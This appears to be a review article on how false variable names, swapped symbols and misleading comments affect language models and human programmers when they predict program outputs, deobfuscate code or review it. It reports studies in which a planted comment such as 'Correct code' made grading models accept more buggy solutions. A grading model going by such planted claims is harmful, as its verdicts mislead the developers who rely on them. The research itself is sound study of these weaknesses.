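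The short programs are also an easier test. In a separate set of 12 programs, GPT-4's answers reflected 76.5% of the changes to single functions but only 17.3% of those to programs that run several tasks at once. Nobody tested GPT-5.2 on the larger programs. One annotator judged all the explanations in the comparison between the two models, though two annotators had reached 96.6% agreement in an earlier round.

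### Correct comments beside false names

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, an April 2026 case study, tested Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent model in any of these experiments. Given readable JavaScript, the model corrected false names. In a program that arranged a network on the screen by simulating forces between its points, Claude recognised from the plus and minus signs that some names meant the opposite of what the code did, and from the structure of the data that others had been swapped. These were single exploratory runs.

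The result was different when the code had been obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read) and the model had to reconstruct a readable version. Claude then kept false names in all eight baseline runs on the network program and all five on a second program, which finds routes. It called the force that pushes points apart `attraction`. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs checked for this, Claude also described the operation correctly in a comment or in its explanation. For instance, it wrote "Repulsion force strength" next to `attraction`.

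So the false name had not misled the model about what the code did. Other results from the case study also suggest that the model was copying the names. It kept `combustion`, which has nothing to do with forces between points, as reliably as `attraction`. Instructions to check the names against the mathematics made no difference, and the false names remained in all 12 runs that compared different instructions. But when asked to write a fresh implementation, the model used `attraction` in only one run out of five, and it kept no false names in the route-finding program.

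Keeping the names may even be correct, because someone who wants to recover the original source code would want its names, including the bad ones. But `attraction` could later mislead another programmer or model that doesn't read the comment.

The evidence is narrow. The replicated part of the study has 192 runs, 183 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The runs cover only two programs and 50 conditions, most with three to six runs each. One person designed the tests, ran them and judged the comments while knowing which names were false. A script counted the names in the code, and a separate check of 20 responses by Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with it on 17.

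A small follow-up also casts doubt on the early runs in which Claude corrected readable code. Fresh copies of the model received a reconstructed program, now readable, with false names and correct comments, and had to verify each name. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each pointed out false names in two of three runs but did not fully correct the code in any.

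## Why would a name affect an answer that does not depend on it?

Names could affect a model's prediction in at least four ways. The model may have memorised the program's output in training, so that familiar names help it recall the answer. It may have learned habits from ordinary code, where a function called `compute_max` almost always returns a maximum. Of the four, only these habits would regularly pull the answer toward what a false name describes. The model may also confuse names that are hard to tell apart, or it may track the program's values poorly and have to guess.

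These explanations predict different results for compute_max([3, 9, 4]), which returns 16:

| Explanation | Effect of placeholder names | Effect of the false name |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model loses answers it had memorised | The same loss, with no special pull toward 9 |
| Habit | The model loses a useful hint | The answer moves toward 9 |
| Mixed-up names | Scattered errors if the names look alike | Little, because the names are ordinary words |
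| Poor tracking | Scattered errors, as with any names | Scattered errors, or 9 if the model also has the habit |

Recall could cause steering if a false name happened to match another program that the model had memorised, but this should be rare. Poor tracking doesn't favour any particular wrong answer, but it can still contribute to steering, because a model that can't track a program has to base its guess on something else, such as the name.

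### Recalling a memorised answer

One way to test for recall is to change a program's input and see whether the model still gives the old output. Le and colleagues did this with programs from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench, using GPT-4o to write new inputs that led to different outputs. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as True and False, because a wrong guess could easily match the old output by chance.

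On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on LiveCodeBench and gave it only twice on ClassEval, both times with the original names.

Some of these matches could be coincidences, since many contest programs return small whole numbers. But GPT-4o generally made more mistakes with look-alike names, which should have produced more coincidences. The fall from 13 matches to 5 is therefore reasonable evidence that familiar names helped GPT-4o recall answers.

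The evidence that lost recall explains the drop in accuracy is much weaker. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's recalled answers but barely changed its accuracy on the original inputs, while look-alike names removed fewer recalled answers but lowered accuracy much more. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same pattern. GPT-4o could evidently work out most of the answers it had memorised, so losing them did little harm.

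### GPT-5.2 and the missing 23 points

The strongest hint of memorisation in a newer model is an odd pattern in Spiess and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval. In one test, they replaced a program's variable names with names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often, so the new names were ordinary words unrelated to the program. In another, they changed only the prompt, telling the model to track types and report exceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

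| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Variable names | 75.8 | 98.4 | 93.9 |
| Other surface features of the code | 76.4 | 95.8 | 87.9 |
| Only the prompt (684 of the 800 programs) | 76.2 | 99.4 | 97.1 |

GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points whichever of these changed. A model that relied on variable names should not lose as much when the names stay the same and only the instructions change. It seems more likely that GPT-5.2 can work out about three quarters of the answers and gets the rest right only when the problems appear in their published form. Its lower score on new inputs also fits this explanation.

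Spiess and colleagues leave the cause open and do not say that GPT-5.2 memorised the benchmark. They suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of a larger model, and that compression may have made it less prone to overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely.

A simpler difference between the models is how much they reasoned at the default settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists that model's default reasoning effort as "none". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" for Gemini 3 Pro, and a developer's test, *GPT-5 の Reasoning.effort に何が指定できるか?*, found "medium" for GPT-5 Nano. So GPT-5.2 most likely answered without reasoning, while the other two reasoned first. GPT-5.2's large loss after renaming is not good evidence that reasoning models are still sensitive to names.

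The original score of 99% is more suspicious because the model wrote out no reasoning. A strong model could plausibly get 76% of these programs right that way, since GPT-4 got 63% in early 2024, but 99% is harder to believe unless the model already knew many of the answers.

But memorisation doesn't fit the prompt result very well. The changed prompt still contained the same functions and inputs, word for word, so if GPT-5.2 had memorised the answers, it should have recalled at least some of them. Instead, its advantage on the published inputs disappeared, with 76.2% right on those and 76.0% on new ones. About 4% of the answers it had previously got right became false reports of an exception, which the new instructions may have encouraged, but these errors explain only a small part of the loss.

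Perhaps GPT-5.2 could recall answers only when it saw the exact original prompt, which is as public as the programs. Or the original run may have differed in some way that nobody noticed. If GPT-5.2 had reasoned only in that run, it would have scored about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, and memorisation would not be needed to explain the result. Spiess and colleagues report no such difference. Repeating the tests at a fixed reasoning setting would show which explanation is right.

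### Habits learned from ordinary code

A model learns to predict text by seeing which words usually go together. In most code, `len` measures length and `+` adds. Researchers can test how strong these associations are by redefining a familiar word or symbol in the prompt.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this in 2023 with Python's built-in functions. Besides having chat models choose between two versions of a program, they measured the probability that older models assigned to each version. Every older model assigned a higher probability to the version that ignored the swap, on every item. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, this preference was generally stronger in larger models. The habit explanation predicts this, because larger models have learned more precisely how programmers normally use `len` and `print`, which ordinary code almost never swaps.

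Memorisation could also have contributed. The wrong version of each function was the original, taken from a public GitHub project with at least 100 stars, so the models may have seen it in training. Larger models tend to memorise more text, which could produce the same trend.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test. They gave models programs in a simplified version of the language C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one condition, familiar symbols traded meanings, so that + subtracted, − added and * divided. If a is 7 and b is 2, a + b is then 5, but a model that uses the usual meaning of + will answer 9. In another condition, the operations kept their usual rules but were written in symbols from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script.

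The new symbols work like placeholder names, because they remove something familiar without suggesting anything false, while the swapped symbols work like misleading names. The variables in the 162 human-written programs had random strings for names, so the names could neither help nor mislead. The table gives the percentage of these programs for which each model got every final value right. The first two models used a chain of thought, and the others are reasoning models.

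| Model | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 27 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B illustrates the effect of habits. It handled 77% of programs correctly when the symbols were new, so it could often follow the rules when no habit conflicted with them. When the symbols had swapped meanings, it handled only 3% correctly. Most of the models could match the rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, even with swapped symbols, so trouble with the formal notation doesn't explain the drop.

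These scores count only right and wrong answers, so they don't prove that the wrong answers came from the symbols' usual meanings. But if the models were just confused about the symbols, the new symbols should have been at least as hard as the swapped ones.

The notation used for the rules mattered too. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test with rules in a second notation, which describes the same language in larger steps. QwQ-32B's score with swapped symbols rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A habit can therefore dominate a model's answers in one version of a task and influence them much less in another, even when the correct answers are the same.

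All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made almost no mistakes on the human-written programs. It did worse on much longer computer-generated programs, which had a median length of 794 lines. On those it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with new ones and 39% with swapped ones. Most of the loss therefore appeared when the symbols were changed at all, and the conflict in meaning added another 8 points to it.

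### Why writing out the steps helps with names but not with symbols

Using a chain of thought did not help models handle swapped symbols. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 25% to 77% with the usual symbols, but with swapped symbols the score fell from 5% to 2%.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a chain of thought makes models less sensitive to false hints in a program. The results may differ because every step of tracing `compute_max` uses + in its usual sense, so the model's habits help it reach the right answer and it doesn't need the function's name. When + means subtraction, the habit of reading it as addition can cause an error at any step, so writing more steps creates more chances for error.

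If so, tests with swapped symbols overstate how much false names will mislead a model. They show that a model can be given the rules and still follow its habits, but most of those habits still lead to the correct answer when names are false. For example, in the Face/Off choice test, the three stronger models chose the answer that matched the code for most programs.

### A simpler task with a different result

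In a follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found that new symbols usually did more harm than swapped ones. They took the same valid programs and made five faulty copies of each, including one that divided by zero and one that used a variable that didn't exist. They then asked open models with at most 32 billion parameters whether each program would run or break one of the rules and, if it broke one, which.

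On the human-written programs, the median drop was 19 percentage points with swapped symbols and 32 with new ones. The smaller drop with swapped symbols is only weak evidence against habits, because the swap changed little that was relevant to this task. `break` and `continue` kept their meanings, and so did the remainder symbol. Of the five kinds of fault, only division by zero looked different, because `6 * 0` was now a division and therefore an error. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on this fault fell after the swap, which they attribute to the models' habits.

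One sixth of the programs divide by zero. A model that missed only these would lose almost 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points, so these programs could explain most of their drop. The new symbols, by contrast, replaced almost every operator and keyword in the language, including `break` and `continue`.

### Names that are easy to mix up

A model tracing a program can confuse similar names. Models read text as tokens, and an unusual name often splits into several, so names that look alike can share most of their tokens. When the model mixes up two names, it gets a wrong value unrelated to what either name means. This explanation therefore predicts that accuracy will fall, but not that answers will shift toward what the names suggest.

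The large drops with look-alike names are the best evidence for this explanation. The symbols from the ancient script may also have lowered accuracy because most models split each one into several tokens, which lengthened the typical human-written program from 81 tokens to 142. Splitting is not the whole problem, though, because accuracy still fell when Marinov and colleagues chose new symbols that each take up a single token. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, for example, dropped from 97% to 68% with one set of rules, even with a chain of thought.

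The renaming test by Spiess and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their new names were common words that were easy to copy and tell apart, but all 14 models still lost some accuracy. The average loss was 2.8 points, excluding GPT-5.2. Some of that may be chance, since eight of the other 13 models had losses that were not statistically significant. The rest probably comes from losing useful hints or from the distraction of irrelevant words.

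### Does a model keep track of the program's values?

When a model answers directly, it has to do any tracing internally, without writing down the values. As it reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's *hidden state*. In *probing*, researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a fact about the program from the hidden state alone. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the hidden state contains information about that fact.

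Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, probed a small model they had trained on programs that move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. The programs use five operations, such as `move` and `turnRight`. Each training example had five pairs of grids, showing the robot's world before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The model never saw the grids for the steps in between. After training, it could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

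Jin and Rinard then checked whether the model kept track of the robot while writing programs. They used probes to predict the robot's direction, its distance from the start and whether it faced an obstacle. Combined accuracy over these three facts was 63% for the simplest of three probes and 82% for the most powerful. Accuracy rose during the second half of training, along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

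However, a powerful probe can produce a misleading result. The hidden state might contain only a list of the operations so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from it. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the operations new meanings, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward, for example. They then trained new probes on the same hidden states to predict where the robot would have gone under the new meanings. If the hidden state were only a list of operations, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

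The new probes did worse. For the middle probe, accuracy fell from 79% to 67% when all the operations changed meaning. The hidden states therefore contained some information about what the operations really do. A probe can partly work out the altered positions from the real ones, so the new probe's 67% doesn't mean that the model tracked the robot badly. The test shows that the probe did not work out the robot's positions entirely by itself, but not how much the model contributed.

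This is evidence that a model can learn to track a program's state just by learning to predict text. It is less relevant to false names because the robot programs have no variables, loops or branches, and the model was writing programs, not predicting their outputs. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trains a model on 17-line programs in which each line but the last sets a variable to a number or to another variable. To find the value of `c` after `a = 5`, `b = a` and `c = b`, the model has to follow the chain back to 5 and ignore unrelated lines. The model first guessed numbers at random, then relied on shortcuts that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chain.

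So the model relied on a shortcut before it learned to trace. The shortcut depended on a line's position and not on what a name meant, since variable names like these have no meaning that could mislead a model.

Neither study tests a program with a false name. A useful experiment would be to train a probe to read the running total in `compute_max` from a model's hidden state. If the probe found 16 when the model answered 9, the model would have tracked the total correctly but still based its answer on the name. If the total was missing or wrong, the model would have had little besides the name to base its answer on. Improving the model's tracing would help in the second case but might not in the first.

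### When should a model that traces badly trust a name?

Trusting names makes sense when tracing is unreliable, so poor tracking and habits are hard to separate. Suppose that a fraction f of names are false and that a model's trace is wrong a fraction e of the time, whatever the name. When the name and the trace disagree, and one of them is right, the odds that it is the name are:

(1 − f) · e : f · (1 − e)

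When the name and the trace disagree, the name is more likely to be right if e, the share of traces with mistakes, is larger than f, the share of names that are false. If f is 2% and e is 1%, the model should trust its trace, which will be right in about two out of three disagreements. A model could therefore stop following false names because it had become better at tracing, even if its habits were as strong as before.

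This would explain why reasoning models, which trace programs much more accurately, are usually harder to mislead. But it doesn't explain o3-mini's results. In the tests by Lam and colleagues, o3-mini at its low reasoning setting got 99% of the LiveCodeBench questions right with the original code, and false hints in comments lowered its score by almost 20 points. Even if all of its usual mistakes were among the questions it got wrong with the hints, it would normally have got about 95% of those questions right. Following the hints made sense only if fewer than about one in twenty were false, and in that test all of them were.

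## Do human programmers make the same mistakes?

Programmers also misread code because of its names. Good names help people understand code faster, and poor ones have led professional developers to give wrong answers they felt sure of. When students and small language models predicted the outputs of the same functions, misleading names lowered the best model's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the students' by only 2.5. However, that experiment had too few human answers to show that people resist misleading names better than models do.

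### Names as shortcuts

In research on how people read programs, a *beacon* is a cue that typically indicates what code does, such as a familiar fragment or a descriptive name. Ruven Brooks proposed in 1983 that programmers use beacons to guess a program's purpose early and then read on with that guess in mind.

Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, showed 45 programmers single lines of code and asked how likely each was to come from a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The lines `m := (x + y) div 2` and `mid := (high + low) div 2` do the same arithmetic, but the programmers rated the second as more typical of a binary search. The line with the function's name, `binarysearch`, got the highest rating.

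Beginners hardly distinguished between the lines. Crosby and colleagues later tracked the eyes of 19 people as they read a binary search. Again, the beginners spread their attention fairly evenly, while the experienced programmers concentrated on the informative parts. So experience seems to make people rely on beacons more.

Descriptive names also save time. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found a mistake in a program's logic about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared when they looked for a syntax error, which they could find without understanding the program. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) describes a similar experiment with 72 professional C# developers, who took longer to understand code with shorter names.

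*Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how programmers understand code. It found that programmers use names, comments and familiar patterns both to form expectations about the code and to check them. A misleading name could therefore prompt a wrong guess and then seem to confirm it.

### Real names that misled professionals

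Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain six Java methods from popular open-source libraries, with each method's name hidden. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others began with single letters (a, b, c and so on) and saw the real names later, in two stages.

The original names clearly helped with three of the methods. Developers who had the names from the start understood one method in 2 to 7 minutes, while the other developers needed 12.5 to 22 minutes.

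The result was different for a method called `replaceChars`, which takes a text and two strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. It replaces each character of the text that appears in `searchChars` with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`. Given "hello", "el" and "ip", it turns every e into i and every l into p, and returns "hippo". Someone who thinks it replaces the whole string "el" with "ip" would expect "hiplo".

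Three of the four developers who saw the original names said within minutes that the parameters made the method's purpose fairly clear, and that it was an ordinary search and replace. One of them changed his mind after reading further, but the other two kept the wrong answer. Everyone who started with single-letter names got it right.

The names seem to have steered the developers who answered wrongly, since both wrong answers were the same and matched what the names suggest. But only two people made this mistake. The developers also had to say what the method was for, and names are normally good evidence of that. The order may also have mattered, because those who started with letters had worked through the operations before they saw the names.

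In a method that shortens a text by cutting out its middle, one variable holds a number although its name suggests a string. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another answered wrongly. All the developers who started with letters in place of the names succeeded in about the same time.

Avidan and Feitelson had not picked these methods for their bad names, and were surprised to find problems in half of them. That is far more than the 1 to 2% rate of naming bugs that Høst and Østvold found in Java, but six methods are a tiny sample, and "problematic" is a looser standard than breaking a statistical rule. Feitelson (2021) points out in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that the original developers presumably did not mean to mislead anyone.

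### Students and models on the same functions

*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match with the tests on language models. In this study, 50 undergraduates predicted the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions, each answering 12 questions in up to 75 minutes. Each of the 20 functions had five versions: one with the original variable names, one with placeholders such as `var_bc5a`, one with misleading names taken at random from other code, and two with a scrambled structure. The function itself had the neutral name `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one, so the original version gave less help than ordinary code would.

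In June 2026, a follow-up study tested seven models from 2023 to 2025, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same functions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers.

| Who predicted the output | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| SmolLM3 3B (reasoning) | 45 | 44 | 34 |
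| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 23 | 12 |
| Code Llama 7B | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Phi-4 Mini (reasoning) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (reasoning) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The students' score fell from 40.5% with the original names to 38.0% with misleading ones, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 63.8% to 51.8%. Placeholder names made almost no difference to either, so something specific to the misleading names caused the model's drop. Those names were taken at random from other code and are often just irrelevant, so they could have either steered the model wrong or distracted it.

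The models' scores are averages over many prompts, including some with instructions not to think, which explains some of the very low scores. With a prompt that included a worked example and instructions to reason carefully, Phi-4 Mini got 65% right with the original names and 45% with misleading ones. Six of the seven models did worse with misleading names under that prompt, although with 20 functions, each answer is worth five percentage points.

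The students did 2.5 points worse with misleading names, but this difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way because it comes from only 131 answers with the original names and 121 with misleading ones. Their true loss could be as large as the model's, so the comparison doesn't show that people resist false names better than models do.

The average also hides that the students' results went in opposite directions in the two languages. In JavaScript, misleading names lowered the students' accuracy from 43% to 26%, similar to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's drop from 58% to 38%. Nearly all of the difference between the students and the model comes from Python, where the students improved from 38% to 50% while the model fell from 70% to 65%.

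Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to make hasty assumptions, and that replacing the names made them trace the code. In one function, students who saw the original names got the text in the output right but missed that the function returns it as a list, while students who saw placeholders did better. But a variable called `letter` seems unlikely to cause that mistake, and on average only six students answered each version of a function, so the improvement in Python could well be chance.

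The response times are better evidence that names misled some students. In most versions, correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones, presumably because students who knew the language well were quick and accurate. With misleading names, correct answers were slower than wrong ones in both languages. We would expect this if some students trusted the names and answered quickly, while others took longer to follow the operations. Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether the quick wrong answers matched what the names suggested, which would have been a more direct test.

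### Did experience protect against false names?

The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). None of the models showed a comparable rise. DeepSeek-Coder gained four points with misleading names, but it gained as much with placeholders. If the students' rise is real, experienced programmers may notice that the names don't fit and start checking the code, which these models failed to do.

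The 55.6% figure is weak evidence. "Most experienced" here means undergraduates who reported more than a year with the language. There were 11 of them for JavaScript and 15 for Python, with six students in both groups, so there were 20 people in all. The published percentages imply that 55.6% is 15 correct answers out of 27, with 4 out of 11 in JavaScript and 11 out of 16 in Python. With four fewer correct answers, it would have been 40.7%, and there would have been no rise. The margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 24 points. That difference is also the most striking of many comparisons between experience groups and versions, some of which will look impressive by chance.

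Experience didn't help much in the rest of the study either. The six students with more than a year of experience in both languages got 34.7% of all their questions right, slightly less than the overall average of 36.5%. Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues studied 66 students who tried to understand deliberately obscured programs, and reached a similar conclusion in *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*.

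Some earlier research even suggests that experience could make misleading cues more harmful. Among the 88 Java developers, naming style affected the more experienced ones but not the less experienced. Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) recount Soloway and Ehrlich's classic finding that breaking familiar patterns made code harder for experienced programmers to understand. Experts may be affected more because they expect code to follow conventions.

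### Do people and models find the same code hard?

The follow-up also ranked the tasks by how often students got them right, and compared this ranking with each model's. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. For the four reasoning models, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

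People and small reasoning models find some of the same tasks difficult, but the overlap isn't strong. The human ranking is unreliable because it is based on only about six answers per task, which would make any real similarity look weaker. On the other hand, the students and all four reasoning models did better in Python than in JavaScript, and that alone would produce some correlation. The ranking also covers all five versions of the functions, including those with a scrambled structure, so it shows that people and models tend to have trouble with the same tasks in general, but not that names mislead them in the same places.

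Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation with the students, at 0.47, but one of the lowest scores. A model can do relatively better on the tasks that people find easier and still fail nearly all of them.

Confident mistakes matter more than hesitant ones because they give a reader no reason to check. Feitelson describes a measure of how deceptive code is, based on the gap between how well people think they understand it and how well they do. The developers who were sure about `replaceChars` are an example of this gap. The 50 students did not rate their confidence, so it can't be compared with the models'.

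The follow-up measured the models' confidence on a separate set of 50 tasks, using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer. Misleading names did not generally make models more confident in their wrong answers. Compared with placeholders, that confidence fell on 26 tasks and rose on 24.

The follow-up does report a danger zone, where the new names greatly changed the code's apparent meaning and also strongly disrupted the model's processing at the names themselves. In that zone, accuracy was 21% and confident mistakes made up 10% of answers, compared with 32% and 5% where both effects were weak. But the 10% is eight answers out of 80, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper's claim that confident mistakes arise only when the two effects coincide also doesn't fit its own figures, since such mistakes made up 8% of answers where the disruption was strong, whatever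 the change in meaning.

None of these studies compares people with the leading models of 2026. The largest model in the follow-up has 8 billion parameters, and the students were not professional programmers. Le and colleagues found that larger models also predict outputs less accurately after renaming, but they did not test people on the renamed programs.

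## Does this make AI code review less reliable?

It probably does, but nobody has measured by how much. Comments that misdescribe a program, or just call it correct, change the verdicts of models that grade code. But these models don't accept every claim they read, and in one comparison they rejected correct code far more often than they accepted buggy code. Most of the evidence comes from short, isolated functions, and none of it shows how many bugs AI reviewers miss in real projects because of false names or comments.

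### Names and comments as a specification

A reviewer, unlike someone predicting an output, also has to know what the code should do. That information usually comes from names, comments and the description of the change. Take this function:

```python
def can_register(age):
    """Return True for anyone aged 18 or over."""
    return age > 18
```

It returns False for an age of 18. A reviewer can't tell from the operations alone that this is a bug, because a rule could admit only people over 18. As with `compute_max`, the reviewer needs the wording to identify the bug.

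In the next function, believing the docstring hides the bug:

```python
def drop_expired(times, now):
    """Remove every expiry time that has already passed."""
    for t in times:
        if t < now:
            times.remove(t)
```

The code appears to do this, but Python goes through the list by position, and removing an item moves the later ones forward, so the loop skips the item after each one it removes. Given [1, 2, 9] and the time 5, it removes 1, skips 2 and leaves [2, 9]. A reviewer who assumes the docstring describes what the loop does has no reason to look further.

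Both docstrings correctly describe what the author wanted the code to do. A good reviewer relies on them for that intent, then works out separately what the code does. Earlier experiments suggest that models can have difficulty with this, because a description of the code's purpose can also affect how they interpret its behaviour.

Names can help find bugs even without a model that understands the program. Pradel and Sen's *DeepBugs* (2018) made small changes to ordinary JavaScript that probably broke it, then trained a classifier to tell the original code from the altered code, partly from the meanings of names. This works because most names are accurate. If a function expects a width and then a height, for example, a call that passes `height` first is suspicious even though it runs. The detectors were 89% to 95% accurate. In real code, they found 102 mistakes, and 68% of their warnings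 were correct.

### How often does documentation contradict the code?

Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, looked for contradictions between code and documentation in 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects. A language model flagged suspicious functions, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They confirmed a contradiction in 211 functions, or about 11% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because they did not check the functions that the model passed. In about three quarters of the confirmed contradictions, the code did something different from what the documentation said or lacked a feature that it described. The rest were mostly mismatches in parameters, types or names.

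This is much higher than the rate of naming bugs that Høst and Østvold found in Java, probably in part because documentation is more detailed than a name and can be wrong in more ways.

One of the contradictions comes from Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web services. A function that counts a team's top-level collections is documented as returning the highest order index plus 1, but the code returns the highest index without adding 1. Which one is wrong depends on how the project numbers its collections. If numbering starts at 1, the highest index already equals the count, and the documentation is wrong. If it starts at 0, the code is wrong, because a team with one collection gets a count of 0. A reviewer has to look elsewhere in the project to find out where the numbering starts.

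Models can find such conflicts, but they also report many that don't matter. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90% to 97% of the functions and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. Many of the reported conflicts were details missing from the documentation, which normally leaves details out because it is meant to be shorter than the code.

DocPrism reduces this by having the model fill in a form. The model summarises the documentation and the code, then answers separate questions about missing features, direct contradictions and undocumented details. Ordinary software then discards the undocumented details. With this method, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 17% of the functions, and 63% of those actually contradicted their documentation. Some of the false alarms came from calls to functions defined elsewhere. The model would have done better to trust the text in one case, where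 the documentation described printing "bug information" and the code printed the result of `info()`. The model objected that it could not tell what `info()` returned.

Older detectors may be much worse on real projects than their scores suggest. C4RLLaMA, a model trained for this task, had a precision of 83% on a benchmark that pairs old documentation with newer versions of the code. When tested on 500 real Java functions with their current documentation, it flagged all of them, and its precision on a sample was 8%. Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, instead looks for comments that go out of date when someone edits the code. A fairly small model that used the structure of the edit scored 4% to 11% higher than larger models trained for the same task. Those results also come from benchmarks, so it is unclear how well the method would work on current projects.

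### Comments that change a grader's verdict

Developers and researchers also use models to grade code when no tests are available. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) checked whether comments affect the grades. They collected 2,000 human solutions to beginner contest problems in five programming languages, half of them correct, and removed all the comments. Six models then read each solution with its problem and used a chain of thought to judge whether the solution was correct.

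In one version, the researchers added the comment "Correct code" at the top. In another, they added two or three comments describing a task the code doesn't perform. This table shows the percentage of Python solutions that four of the models accepted. In each cell, the first number is for correct solutions and the second is for incorrect ones.

| Model | No comments | "Correct code" | False description |
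|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 36.9 | 92.2 / 49.0 | 60.5 / 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 36.5 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 19.3 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 48.7 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 16.5 | 83.3 / 41.9 | 24.5 / 7.0 |

A comment that gave no evidence made every model accept more solutions, including many more incorrect ones. The false descriptions made the models accept fewer. Neither kind of comment changed whether the code solved the problem, which was the question here, though a reviewer might reasonably complain about a comment that describes the wrong task.

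The comments mostly changed how often the models accepted a solution, whether or not it was right. Llama's overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71% with the comment "Correct code", because it had been rejecting half of the correct solutions. That improvement would be of little use to a project where accepting a bug does more harm than rejecting good code.

Comments about the author had weaker effects. Saying that an expert had written the code changed GPT-4o's acceptance rates in Python by less than three points. Saying that a beginner had written it made most models somewhat stricter.

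Moon and colleagues also replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters. The share of incorrect Python solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted rose from 19% to 31%, and the share of correct ones rose from 64% to 73%. The researchers suggest that long names make code look more sophisticated. The model may instead have found fewer objections, valid or not, when the names had no meaning. A test with Gemini 2.0 Flash supports the first explanation, because its judgements became more favourable as the random names got longer.

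### When models reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that when models misjudge code, they usually reject a correct program rather than accept a buggy one. If models simply trusted descriptions, they should do the opposite and accept buggy code that comes with a convincing description of what it is supposed to do. The study used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether each program met the written requirement. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts on two of the three benchmarks when the models answered only yes or no.

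| Model | HumanEval: accepted buggy code | HumanEval: rejected correct code | MBPP: accepted buggy code | MBPP: rejected correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 26.2 | 3.7 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 25.6 | 10.3 | 34.7 |
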